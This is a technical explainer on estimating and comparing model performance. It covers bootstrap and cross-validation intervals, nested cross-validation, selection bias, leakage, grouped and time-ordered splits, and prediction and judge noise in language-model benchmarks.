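The bootstrap can also measure the variance of a resampled score, if every step of the estimate is repeated on each resample. In the *two-stage bootstrap*, the team would draw 200 examples with replacement, treat them as a new dataset, and compute a full performance estimate on them, for example with the .632+ rule, which needs its own inner resamples. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates would form the interval. Even with only ten inner resamples per round, this takes about 11,000 fits. The *location-shifted bootstrap* needs less computation. It resamples only the score on the training data, then moves the interval down by the estimated optimism.

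Using cross-validation as the inner estimate can inflate scores, because a resample contains copies of cases and five-fold cross-validation scatters them across folds. More than half of the test cases in each fold then have an identical copy in the training set, and a model that memorises gets those right. Roth reran five-fold cross-validation on 500 resamples per dataset and got 67% coverage for logistic regression but 22% for decision trees. He attributes the low coverage for trees to their instability. Copies shared between training and test sets are at least as likely a cause, since they would raise the scores of trees and leave logistic regression almost unaffected.

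*Bootstrap case cross-validation* holds out all copies of an example together, so that no fit is tested on an example it was trained on. It needs one fit for every distinct example in every resample, or more than 30,000 fits for 500 examples and 100 resamples.

### Thirteen methods compared

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested 13 ways of building an interval on 19 problems, nine of them regression and ten classification. Each problem needed millions of rows, to give each of 500 repetitions fresh data and leave 100,000 rows for measuring the true error. The only suitable existing dataset, on detecting the Higgs boson, came from a physics simulation. They generated the other 18, seven of them with a language model trained to imitate real tables. The first round used linear or logistic regression (with and without a ridge penalty), decision trees and random forests. They then tested the best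 interval methods on gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and the lasso.

A method passed the first screening if its 95% intervals had at least 85% coverage on average and were no more than about twice as wide as necessary. Further checks left five methods: the single split, the interval of Bayle and colleagues, the corrected t, conservative Z, and nested cross-validation.

- With 100 and 500 examples, conservative Z and nested cross-validation had remarkably accurate coverage, with intervals slightly wider than necessary. Nested cross-validation needed at least 25 reshuffles before its widths became steady.
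- The corrected t had excellent average coverage from 100 to 10,000 examples, but only with 90/10 splits. Smaller training sets shifted the interval too far towards pessimism. The intervals narrowed until about 50 splits, and 25 captured most of the gain. At 10,000 examples, coverage for decision trees got worse as the number of splits rose.
- At 1,000 examples and above, conservative Z was slightly more accurate than the corrected t and somewhat wider. Nested cross-validation, which they cut to three reshuffles to save time, did notably worse for the neural network.
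- A single 90/10 split fell about 4 points short of 95% coverage. Its intervals were much wider than those of the corrected t, and its estimate was poor. For random forests on 1,000 Higgs examples, it was typically off by about 5 points, against 1.6 to 2.4 for the other four methods.

The cost depends mainly on the number of fits. The table gives the average time in seconds for a random forest of 50 trees.

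| Method | Fits | 100 examples | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 90/10 split | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Bayle and colleagues, ten folds | 10 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Corrected t, 25 splits | 25 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Nested, 3 reshuffles | 75 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 17.2 | 54.2 | 119.8 |
| Conservative Z, 10 halvings, 5 splits | 105 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 49.7 | 104.6 |
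| Nested, 10 reshuffles | 250 | 40.6 | 46.3 | 54.7 | 181.7 | 393.3 |
| Nested, 200 reshuffles | 5,000 | 810 | 917 | – | – | – |

For datasets of up to 100 examples, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 reshuffles, or conservative Z with 25 halvings and at least ten splits in each half. For larger datasets, they recommend the corrected t with at least 25 splits of 90/10, or conservative Z with 10 halvings and five splits in each half. The corrected t and conservative Z need only one score per split, so they could also be used for AUC or F1, though the benchmark did not test this. Nested cross-validation needs a loss for each example.

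The main results, including these averages, exclude three regression problems on which every method failed. Two had outcomes with extreme outliers, and two had strongly correlated features that made linear models unstable. Capping the largest errors improved coverage considerably. Even the recommended methods tended to do worse when training involved more randomness, as with automatic tuning, and none of them explicitly accounts for that randomness. The benchmark covers only independent examples. It tested high-dimensional data at a single size, 500 examples with up to 6,400 features, where all three of the best methods did well.

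The team's 200 examples fall between the tested sizes of 100 and 500. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and its scores vary only because of the test examples, the corrected margin from 25 splits of 90/10 would be about 7 points. The margin would be 5.5 points with the interval of Bayle and colleagues, and about 17.5 points with a single split of 20 test examples. If training takes seconds, the 625 fits of nested cross-validation with 25 reshuffles are practical and give a useful check.

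### Deciding that one procedure beats another

The corrected t interval also works for comparing two training procedures. The team trains both on every split, records the gap between their scores, and applies the formula to the gaps. Suppose that over 25 splits of 90/10 the new procedure leads by 3 points on average and the gaps have a standard deviation of 6 points. The naive standard error is 1.2 points and the margin of error is 2.5, so the lead looks real. The corrected standard error is 6 × √(1/25 + 1/9), or 2.3 points, and the margin is 4.8, so the lead could easily be chance. With the naive formula, a researcher could make almost any lead look significant by adding splits.

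Dietterich's 5×2 cross-validation test, from 1998, reduces the overlap between training sets by running two-fold cross-validation five times, so the two training sets within each run share no examples. However, it compares procedures trained on half the data, which is 100 examples for the team, and their ranking may differ at 200. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues used the test to build intervals for a single procedure, a purpose it was not designed for. Coverage for random forests was about 90% on small datasets and dropped sharply on larger ones.

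Bates and colleagues cite earlier theory that choosing the better of two models is, in a sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either. Pairing cancels much of the evaluation noise in a comparison, as it does for two models on one test set. But noise from the training data, which the naive formula ignores, then makes up a larger share of the total. Suppose it adds 1.5 points of uncertainty, both to a single score and to the gap between two. A single score on 200 examples has 2.8 points of evaluation noise, and training noise raises the total only to 3.2. If the two procedures disagree on just 4% of examples, the gap between them has 1.4 points of evaluation noise, and the total is 2.1. An interval that ignored training noise would be 12% too narrow for the score and about a third too narrow for the gap.

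Alexandre Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that the problem can persist however large the dataset grows. They studied a simple relative of the lasso that fits a linear regression and then shrinks its coefficients, setting small ones to zero. This procedure is stable enough for the 2020 interval to be valid, but the difference between two versions of it is not, even in a linear problem with few features. In their simulations, intervals for the difference between two lasso fits were also invalid. Showing that each procedure is stable therefore does not justify an interval for the difference between them.

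Chance in training can also reverse a comparison. When Roth changed only the random seed, the apparent winner between two algorithms changed in about 10% of cases. Averaging over seeds removes that source of error, but it does not measure how the gap between the algorithms would change with a different 200 examples. Measuring that takes several datasets from the same source. A team with only one dataset has to split it, so every comparison is between procedures trained on less data.

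## Why can a score be too high even when every test example was held out?

Averaging more splits makes a score steadier, and a good interval shows how steady it is, but neither helps with an error that shifts the score in the same direction on every split. Two common errors of this kind are reporting the best of several scores and splitting data at random when some of the examples are related. Either can make the score far too high, even though no model is scored on its own training examples.

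### The best of several equal candidates

Suppose the team tries ten versions of its classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 40 test examples. The typical chance error is 6.3 points, so some versions score above 80% and some below. If the ten scores vary independently, the highest one averages 89.2%, so reporting it would overstate the classifier's accuracy by about 9 points on average.

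The excess is roughly

c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where c is the average value of the highest of m draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. The square root is the standard error of one score, so the excess grows as the test set shrinks. Adding candidates raises it more slowly. The table gives the excess in points for a true accuracy of 80%. These figures allow for the skew of the binomial distribution, which makes most of them slightly smaller than the formula does.

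| Test examples | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

*Model validation in machine learning* gives an example with 50 candidates that are each right 86% of the time. On 200 test examples, the best of them has an expected score of 91.2%.

The scores of real candidates are rarely independent, because the candidates make many of the same errors. Chance error that all the scores share moves them up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. If the scores have correlation r, the excess is multiplied by about √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the figures in the table.

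Cross-validation does not remove the excess. If the team runs five-fold cross-validation for each of ten settings, each setting is scored on 200 held-out answers, so the second row of the table applies. The best setting's score would be up to about 4 points too high, even though each answer came from a model that had not seen that example.

### Brain scans with scrambled labels

Varoquaux showed the effect on real brain scans of a person looking at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every other recording session, so any classifier should have had 50% accuracy. He then cross-validated almost 50 standard analysis pipelines, which differed in which of two classifiers they used, how many brain locations they kept, and how much they smoothed the images.

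| Sessions used | Highest score among the pipelines |
|---|---|
| 12 | 52% |
| 6 | 57% |
| 4 | 71% |

The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions. But with four sessions, a researcher who kept only the best pipeline could have reported 71% accuracy on data that contained no signal.

Selection alone probably does not explain the 71%. If 50 pipelines guessed independently on 100 unrelated scans, the best would score about 61% on average, and the best of 50 guessing pipelines as similar as these should score lower. The average score of all the pipelines also differed noticeably between subsets of sessions. Varoquaux suggests that the person's attention may have fluctuated, or that the scans were so strongly correlated that about 100 of them did not represent the two conditions well.

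### Nested cross-validation for tuning

Researchers can avoid the bias that comes from selecting a model by treating the selection as part of the learning procedure and scoring the whole procedure on data not used to make the choice. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone as the first to distinguish between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

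Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested what happens when researchers use the same cross-validation to choose a classifier's settings and to estimate its error. They tuned two kinds of classifier on random data in which the classes did not differ, and compared the cross-validated error of the best settings with the error on independent data. The cross-validated error was much too low, while nested cross-validation, which keeps the two steps separate, gave an almost unbiased estimate.

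Cawley and Talbot (2010) explain in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a search over settings can overfit the score that guides it, just as a model can overfit its training examples. The more the score varies by chance, the more the search can overfit it, so they argue that low variance matters at least as much as low bias in a score used to choose settings.

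Suppose the team wants to choose among 20 settings. With five outer and five inner folds, nested cross-validation works as follows.

1. Set one outer fold of 40 examples aside.
2. Cut the other 160 into five inner folds of 32. For each of the 20 settings, run five-fold cross-validation on these 160 examples, training on 128 and scoring on 32 each time. This takes 100 fits.
3. Pick the setting with the best inner score, train one model with it on all 160 examples, and score that model on the 40 from step 1.
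4. Start again with the next outer fold set aside, and average the five outer scores.

If S is the number of settings, the total is

outer folds × (inner folds × S + 1)

or 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits for the team. The inner scores only choose settings, and the team discards them afterwards. Bates and colleagues' method for error bars shares only the name.

The five outer rounds may choose different settings, so the average outer score describes the whole procedure of searching the 20 settings and then training, rather than any single setting. To get a model to deploy, the team repeats the search on all 200 examples and trains on them with the winning setting, which takes another 101 fits. If the winning setting changes from one outer fold to the next, the search may be fitting noise, and a shorter list of settings may be better.

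Every step that learns from the data belongs inside the cross-validation loops, including choosing features, filling in missing values, balancing the classes and setting the probability threshold for a positive prediction. *Model validation in machine learning* illustrates the danger of leaving a step outside with a constructed example of 60 cases, random labels and 10,000 meaningless features. Choosing the features once, using all 60 labels, gives 93.3% accuracy in cross-validation, while choosing them again within each training set gives 51.7%.

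The number of fits grows quickly with the size of the search. By the same guide's count, trying every combination of five settings with four values each takes 51,210 fits with ten outer folds and five inner folds. Trying 100 random combinations instead takes 5,010.

### How large the optimism is in radiomics

Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, measured the error on 32 public datasets with 114 to 969 samples each, many of them with far more features than samples. He split each dataset in half. On one half, he searched over three ways of ranking features, six numbers of features to keep and four classifiers with their own settings, using a validation scheme to choose the best combination and estimate its AUC. He then refitted that combination on the same half and measured its AUC on the other half. He repeated this process ten times per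 dataset, and the table gives the averages.

| Scheme on the first half | Estimated AUC | AUC on the other half | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold, one run | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.092 |
| Five-fold, five runs | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.062 |
| Ten-fold, one run | 0.763 | 0.662 | 0.102 |
| Ten-fold, five runs | 0.744 | 0.668 | 0.076 |
| 30% held out, five-fold tuning on the rest | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
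| Nested, five outer and ten inner folds | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.000 |
| Nested, ten outer and five inner folds | 0.667 | 0.662 | 0.005 |

Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of about 0.75 for models that actually reached 0.66. Running five-fold cross-validation five times instead of once removed only about a third of its excess. This reduction fits Cawley and Talbot's argument, because when scores are less noisy, the search is less likely to select a model that scored well by chance.

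Nested cross-validation barely changed the quality of the final model. In this design it supplied only the estimate, and ordinary cross-validation still chose the settings of the model that was applied to the other half. Holding out 30% of the examples also gave an almost unbiased estimate, but its errors varied more from split to split.

Nested cross-validation can also supply a better model. It trains one tuned model per outer fold, and averaging these models' predictions gave an AUC of 0.673 with five outer folds and 0.680 with ten. Averaging probably helped because the models had different settings and so made different errors. Averaging the models from an ordinary cross-validation, which all share one setting, did worse than refitting.

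The excess was larger in smaller datasets but was not significantly related to the number of features. Demircioğlu then ran the experiment on 110 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection in which examples usually outnumber features, and the excess for ordinary cross-validation was only about 0.008. These datasets were easier than the radiomics ones, with an average AUC of 0.89 against 0.66, and some had up to 5,000 examples. The search also did not include feature selection. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

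### When one loop is enough

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that most people who only want to choose a classifier can skip the outer loop. They compared nested and ordinary "flat" cross-validation using 12 learning algorithms on 115 real two-class datasets. The algorithm flat cross-validation selected was generally about as good, for practical purposes, as the one nested cross-validation selected. They accept that the flat cross-validation score is biased, and limit their claim to algorithms with relatively few settings to tune.

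The best-of-m calculation shows why that limit matters. Suppose one algorithm has a single setting, another has 50, and every setting has a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 examples, the second algorithm's best score would be up to 6 points too high, while the first algorithm's score would be right on average. Flat cross-validation would therefore usually favour the second algorithm. If both had about ten settings, their scores would be too high by similar amounts, so the comparison would be fairer.

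*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of molecules from their structure, finds that selection bias may be absent or negligible even without nesting when researchers compare only a few stable models. It also warns against trying to cancel the bias by holding out more data in a single loop. Holding out more makes each model worse, which offsets the optimism. In one of its experiments, the score was still optimistic with 40% held out and pessimistic with 80%. The two biases cancelled somewhere in between, but that point depends on the data, the method and the number of models tried, so nobody can know it in advance.

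*Model validation in machine learning* notes that nesting also adds little when researchers fix every choice before looking at the data, or when they use a sufficiently large independent test set once, after making all their choices.

The team can choose among a handful of settings with one cross-validation loop, but it needs an outer loop or fresh examples if it also wants to publish the chosen setting's accuracy.

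### The winner's curse in prompt search

Selection bias can arise without any retraining. People who use a finished language model often try many prompts on benchmark questions and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting bias the winner's curse. It distinguishes the winning prompt's score from the performance to expect on new questions if someone repeats the whole search and deploys the prompt it returns.

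The SIREN method starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist of prompts, and it uses questions that the search had not used. It randomly splits these questions in half, gives each prompt a weight based on its score on one half, and computes the weighted average score on the other half. It repeats this ten times and averages the results.

The tests of SIREN used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The winner's score on all the evaluation questions exceeded the reference value by 3.1 or 1.4 points in mathematics and by 1.9 or 1.0 points in law, depending on the search method. SIREN was within 0.2 points of the reference on average.

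Those gaps overstate the effect of luck. They are measured against the score of SIREN's own weighted rule, and in these experiments the weights were nearly equal. A prompt that scored 30% got only about 5% more weight than one that scored 25%. The reference score was therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a prompt that is really better than average should score above it even without luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can mix estimation error with a difference between reporting rules.

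Another of their comparisons better isolates the effect of selection. When they picked the winner on one half of the questions, scored it on the other half and averaged over ten splits, the scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's score on all the questions. This gap may slightly overstate the optimism, because a winner picked on half the questions is on average a little worse than one picked on all of them. A gap of less than one point is small compared with the chance error on a few hundred questions, but it could still reverse a close comparison between a tuned prompt and the default one.

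### Related examples on both sides of a split

The other cause of inflated scores is related examples in the training and test sets. Suppose the team's 200 examples are ten scans from each of 20 patients, and all of a patient's scans have the same label. Random five-fold splitting puts about two of each patient's scans in the test set and the rest in the training set. A flexible model can learn to recognize each patient's anatomy and associate it with the right diagnosis. The score then measures performance on new scans of patients already in the training data. A hospital using the model to diagnose new patients would get worse results.

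The same problem arises when the data contain several passages from one document, several recordings from one session or both eyes of one person. The remedy is to split by group, which keeps each group within one fold. The team would shuffle its 20 patients and put four in each fold. Each test set would still have 40 scans, but all of them would come from patients who were not in the training data. Grouped five-fold cross-validation takes five fits, as the ordinary kind does. Leaving out one patient at a time would take 20.

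Grouping takes priority over stratification, because folds with balanced classes still give misleading scores if a patient's scans are in both the training and test sets. If the team tunes its classifier, the inner folds must also keep each patient's scans together, or the search may select settings that help the classifier recognise patients. If some patients have many more scans than others, the team also has to decide whether each scan or each patient counts equally in the average.

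The right grouping depends on how people will use the model. A device that will monitor one person for months can reasonably train on that person's earlier recordings, but a model intended for new hospitals needs to be tested on hospitals left out of training. In a constructed example with three hospitals from *Model validation in machine learning*, random splitting gives an accuracy of 93.0%, while leaving out each hospital in turn gives 89%, 80% and 61%. The guide recommends reporting these three results separately, because three hospitals are too few to show how the model would do in hospitals generally.

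### Fewer independent answers than examples

Related examples also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose each patient contributes m scans, and the model's right-or-wrong answers on two scans of the same patient have correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of one answer, the average of one patient's m answers has variance

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

With unrelated scans the variance would be σ²/m, so dependence multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. N scans are then worth only

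N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the team's 200 scans are worth about 36 independent ones. The standard error of an 80% score rises from 2.8 points to 6.6. *Model validation in machine learning* works through a larger case, in which 600 segments of brain-wave recordings come from 30 people and ρ is 0.6. These are worth about 48 independent segments. Since researchers rarely know ρ, the guide suggests treating the number of people as the main measure of sample size.

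Grouped splitting does not recover the lost information. It removes the optimism, but the team still has only 20 patients.

Repeating random splits does not fix either problem. If the team averages 100 random splits of its scans, the score converges on the accuracy for scans of known patients, and its scatter shrinks. In the same guide's made-up results for the 600 brain-wave segments, random ten-fold cross-validation gives an accuracy of 97.0%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points across folds. Leaving out one person at a time gives 71.0%, with results for individual people ranging from 50% to 95%. A researcher who chose the estimate that varied less would choose the one that is 26 points too high for new people.

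### Splitting by time

Examples from neighbouring days are also dependent because they resemble each other, and the world changes between training a model and using it. A random split lets the model train on examples from both before and after each test case, which is impossible in real use.

Suppose the team collected 20 examples a month for ten months. In a time-ordered evaluation, it would train on months one to five and test on month six, then train on months one to six and test on month seven, and so on up to month ten. The five tests would cover only 100 of the 200 examples, so the standard error would be at least 4 points. Input features must also use only information available at the time of each prediction.

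The first of these models would train on just 100 examples, so a low score could be due to the small training set, change over time, or both. Roth separated the two effects by running the same sequence of training and test sizes on shuffled rows. Any gap between the shuffled and time-ordered scores is then due to time.

He applied this to 14 public datasets with genuine timestamps. On average, random splitting gave an AUC 0.023 higher than time-ordered testing. The gap was positive in only eight of the 14, so the average depended on a few datasets where the data changed over time. The largest gap, 0.12, was for credit card fraud in a sample of 20,000 rows, but it fell to 0.013 on all 284,000 rows. He used 92 datasets of currency prices as a control because he expected them to have no exploitable pattern, and their average gap was −0.006.

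### Which mistakes matter most

Leakage occurs when information about the test examples reaches the training or selection of a model. Roth measured many kinds of leakage on his 2,047 public datasets by running five-fold cross-validation correctly, then again with one deliberate mistake, and recording the difference in AUC. To see how the differences depend on the amount of data, he repeated four of the experiments on subsamples of up to 493 larger datasets.

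| Rows | Scaling features using all rows | Best of ten random seeds | Best of ten models by test score | Oversampling the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.137 | 0.115 | 0.247 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.177 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.039 | – |

Textbooks often warn against computing each feature's mean and spread from all the data before splitting. In Roth's experiments, that mistake made almost no difference. *Model validation in machine learning* constructs an example in which it raises measured accuracy by almost 6 points, but the data in that example come in batches that differ in both their measurements and their class proportions. Such cases may exist in practice, but they were not typical of Roth's datasets.

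Choosing by test score mattered much more. For a dataset of 200 rows, like the team's, picking the best of ten models raised the AUC by 0.068. Some of this gain may be real, because Roth compared the winner with a model picked at random, and the winner may be the better model. He estimated the part due to luck from the gain he got by picking the best random seed, since seeds should not differ in true quality. By this estimate, luck explained nearly all of the gain at 200 rows and about a tenth at 10,000.

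That breakdown is rough. If the seed gain were only chance error, it should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, or by a factor of about six between 50 and 2,000 rows, but it shrank by a factor of only 2.3. It then fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, much faster than chance error would, although the larger sizes also used a different group of datasets. Roth's two seed experiments also gave different results. In one, the best of ten seeds gave an average gain of 0.045. In the other, the gain was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed.

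Choosing features using the labels of all the rows before splitting the data raised the AUC by an average of only 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, the average increase was 0.018, and it reached 0.10 on some of them. Radiomics datasets usually have more than one feature for every ten rows.

Duplicates can inflate scores more. Oversampling balances the data by copying examples from the rarer class, and if researchers do this before splitting, copies of one example can end up in both the training and test sets. Oversampling before splitting inflated the score by 0.177 at 200 rows. The popular SMOTE method, which generates slightly altered copies, inflated it by almost the same amount as exact copying. When Roth copied test rows into the training set, the effect was smallest for naive Bayes and largest for unpruned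 decision trees, which can memorise individual examples.

Roth's ranking of these mistakes may not hold for medical data or other grouped data. Public benchmarks usually omit the columns that identify patients or customers, so he could test grouped splitting on only one dataset, of ad clicks, where random splitting raised the AUC by 0.01. The large gaps in *Model validation in machine learning* come from invented results. Neither source measures how much grouping matters across real medical datasets.

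### Choosing a validation design

*Model validation in machine learning* recommends first deciding what will be new when people use the model, such as a patient, a hospital or a later month, and then counting how many of these the data contain. The rest of its advice depends on that number.

| Independent units | Recommended design |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Repeated five-fold, stratified or grouped |
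| 100 to 1,000 | Repeated five-fold or ten-fold, with nested loops if the data guide any choices |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | One run of five-fold or ten-fold is often enough |
| More than 10,000 | One split into training, validation and test sets |

The guide calls these ranges working guides, not universal thresholds. If the team's 200 examples come from 200 patients, the dataset falls in the second row. If they come from 20 patients, it falls in the first, where the guide recommends keeping each patient's scans together and reporting the spread of results across patients.

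The guide also suggests two checks for leakage. In the first, the team shuffles the labels and reruns everything, including feature selection and tuning. The score on a balanced two-class problem should then be about 50%, and a clearly higher score suggests a leak. If the examples come in groups, the team has to shuffle labels by whole group. In the second, the team repeats the evaluation holding out larger units, such as patients instead of scans, and checks whether the score drops sharply.

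Neither check can restore a test set that has already influenced a decision. If the team changes its model after seeing a test result, the guide treats that test set as development data, and the team needs new examples to get an unbiased score.

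## What helps when the model is already trained?

If the team receives a finished classifier, such as a language model that it can query but not retrain, cross-validation and repeated splitting don't help, because they get their gains from retraining. The team needs no training examples, so it can test on all 200. Splitting them into five equal folds and averaging the fold scores gives the same result as averaging over all 200, with the same standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging scores from random subsets would be slightly less precise. The bootstrap can still put an interval around the score, but it cannot make the score more precise.

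### Two kinds of noise

A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, the error caused by this randomness, from data noise, the error caused by using one set of questions rather than another equally good set.

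Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering item i correctly. The between-item variance, b, is how much pᵢ varies from item to item. The within-item variance, w, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single answer to a given item. The average of r answers to item i misses pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/r, and pᵢ itself differs from the overall accuracy with variance b. Over n independent items, the variance of the score is therefore

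(b + w/r)/n

With one answer per item, b + w equals p(1 − p), which gives the binomial formula used earlier. Wang found that a U-shaped distribution describes the pᵢ well, meaning that a model gets many items right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. This distribution, a Beta with parameters p and 1 − p, makes b and w equal, so each is 0.08 for a model that is right 80% of the time.

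| Items | Answers per item | Total answers | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 | ±7.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 | ±5.8 |
| 100 | unlimited | – | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |

Collecting ten answers per item cuts the within-item variance from 0.08 to 0.008 but leaves the between-item variance unchanged. On these assumptions, adding a second set of 100 items improves precision as much as repeating the first set without limit. New items help less if they resemble the old ones. *Enough is enough*, a post on diminishing returns in benchmarks, points out that precision grows in proportion to the number of items only if the model's ability is the sole link between results on different items.

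Researchers often run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores, but this spread leaves out data noise. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark partly from 50 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified. In one setting, GPT-5 solved 40.0% of the 50, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three runs. The choice of tasks adds a standard error of almost 7 points, and correcting for the pool of only 500 tasks reduces this by just 5%. The spread across runs is enough only when the goal is to measure performance on those exact items, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

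The spread of a few run averages is a crude measure even of prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions with coin-toss answers. Calculating the variance within each question and then averaging over questions gave an estimate about 500 times less variable than comparing the five run scores.

### How many answers per prompt

Repetition matters more when the evaluator wants a verdict on each item. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small language models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different labels in different runs.

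For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen drew smaller samples from these responses and checked how often the sample's most common label matched that of the full set. The full set had five responses at a single temperature and 20 when he pooled all four temperatures.

| Responses per request | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
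| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 96.3% |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature zero, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures and ten when pooling. These numbers are probably too low to reach the promised agreement, because each small sample is part of the set treated as the truth. The judge also causes some of the disagreement. For 9 of the 154 requests to which the Qwen 2.5 model gave five identical responses at temperature zero, the judge labeled those responses differently.

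The most common label is also the wrong summary for some purposes. Suppose a model complies with each request 10% of the time. Majority labels would put its compliance rate at zero, while one response per request would correctly give about 10%. A user who tried the same request ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one compliant response. An evaluator who wants the average rate should use extra queries on new requests, but one who wants to know whether a particular request can ever succeed needs to try that request many times.

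### Comparing two fixed models

Repetition is much more useful for comparisons. When two models answer the same items, the variance of the gap between their scores is

(b_gap + (w₁ + w₂)/r)/n

where b_gap measures how much the difference between the two models' chances of success varies from item to item, and w₁ and w₂ are their within-item variances. Similar models tend to find the same items hard, so b_gap is often small. Most of the remaining noise is then the kind that repetition removes.

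Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. If two models are tested on separate problem sets and answer each problem once, the gap between their scores must reach 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Either testing both models on the same problems or averaging over many answers per problem lowers this threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

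For pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half of that from prediction noise. Which source is larger can depend on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang's evidence all comes from tests with right-or-wrong answers, and he did not account for groups of related items.

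### When a language model is the judge

Many benchmarks have no answer key, so evaluators ask another language model to score each response. Judges are cheap, which makes it easy to add items, but they bring an error that more items cannot reduce. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates the error variance of a system's average score as

σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

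Here n_i is the number of items, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge scores a response. A system is a model with a particular prompt. The first term arises because systems do better on some items than others, and the second because judges favour some systems over others. The third covers combinations of system, item and judge, and the last covers differences between a judge's repeated scores of the same response. The σ²_sj term does not contain n_i, so with one judge it stays at full size however many items there are.

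To measure the terms, Anand had nine judges score at least 42 systems on four sets of items, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. He defines reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, and takes 0.8 as the usual standard. The table gives the highest reliability a single judge could reach with unlimited items, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items. He treats the six current judges as the main panel because the other three include a deliberately weak model and an outdated one.

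| Items | Limit, six current judges | Limit, all nine | Judges needed, six current | Judges needed, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 | 2 |
| Items chosen to separate systems | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 | 2 |

The scoring instructions matter as much as the panel of judges. On the same MT-Bench prompts, replacing Anand's general instructions with the benchmark's own template, 10-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

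Anand then compared these errors with published claims. With one judge and 30 items, the smallest reliably detectable difference was 0.58 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 published improvements, converted to the same scale, was 0.28. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference that its usual 80 items could detect. These thresholds come from the nine-judge panel and the general instructions, so they are on the high side. They may also be too strict for a paper that compares two versions of one model, since a judge biased towards the model's style will probably score both versions higher. But most of the claimed improvements are far below them.

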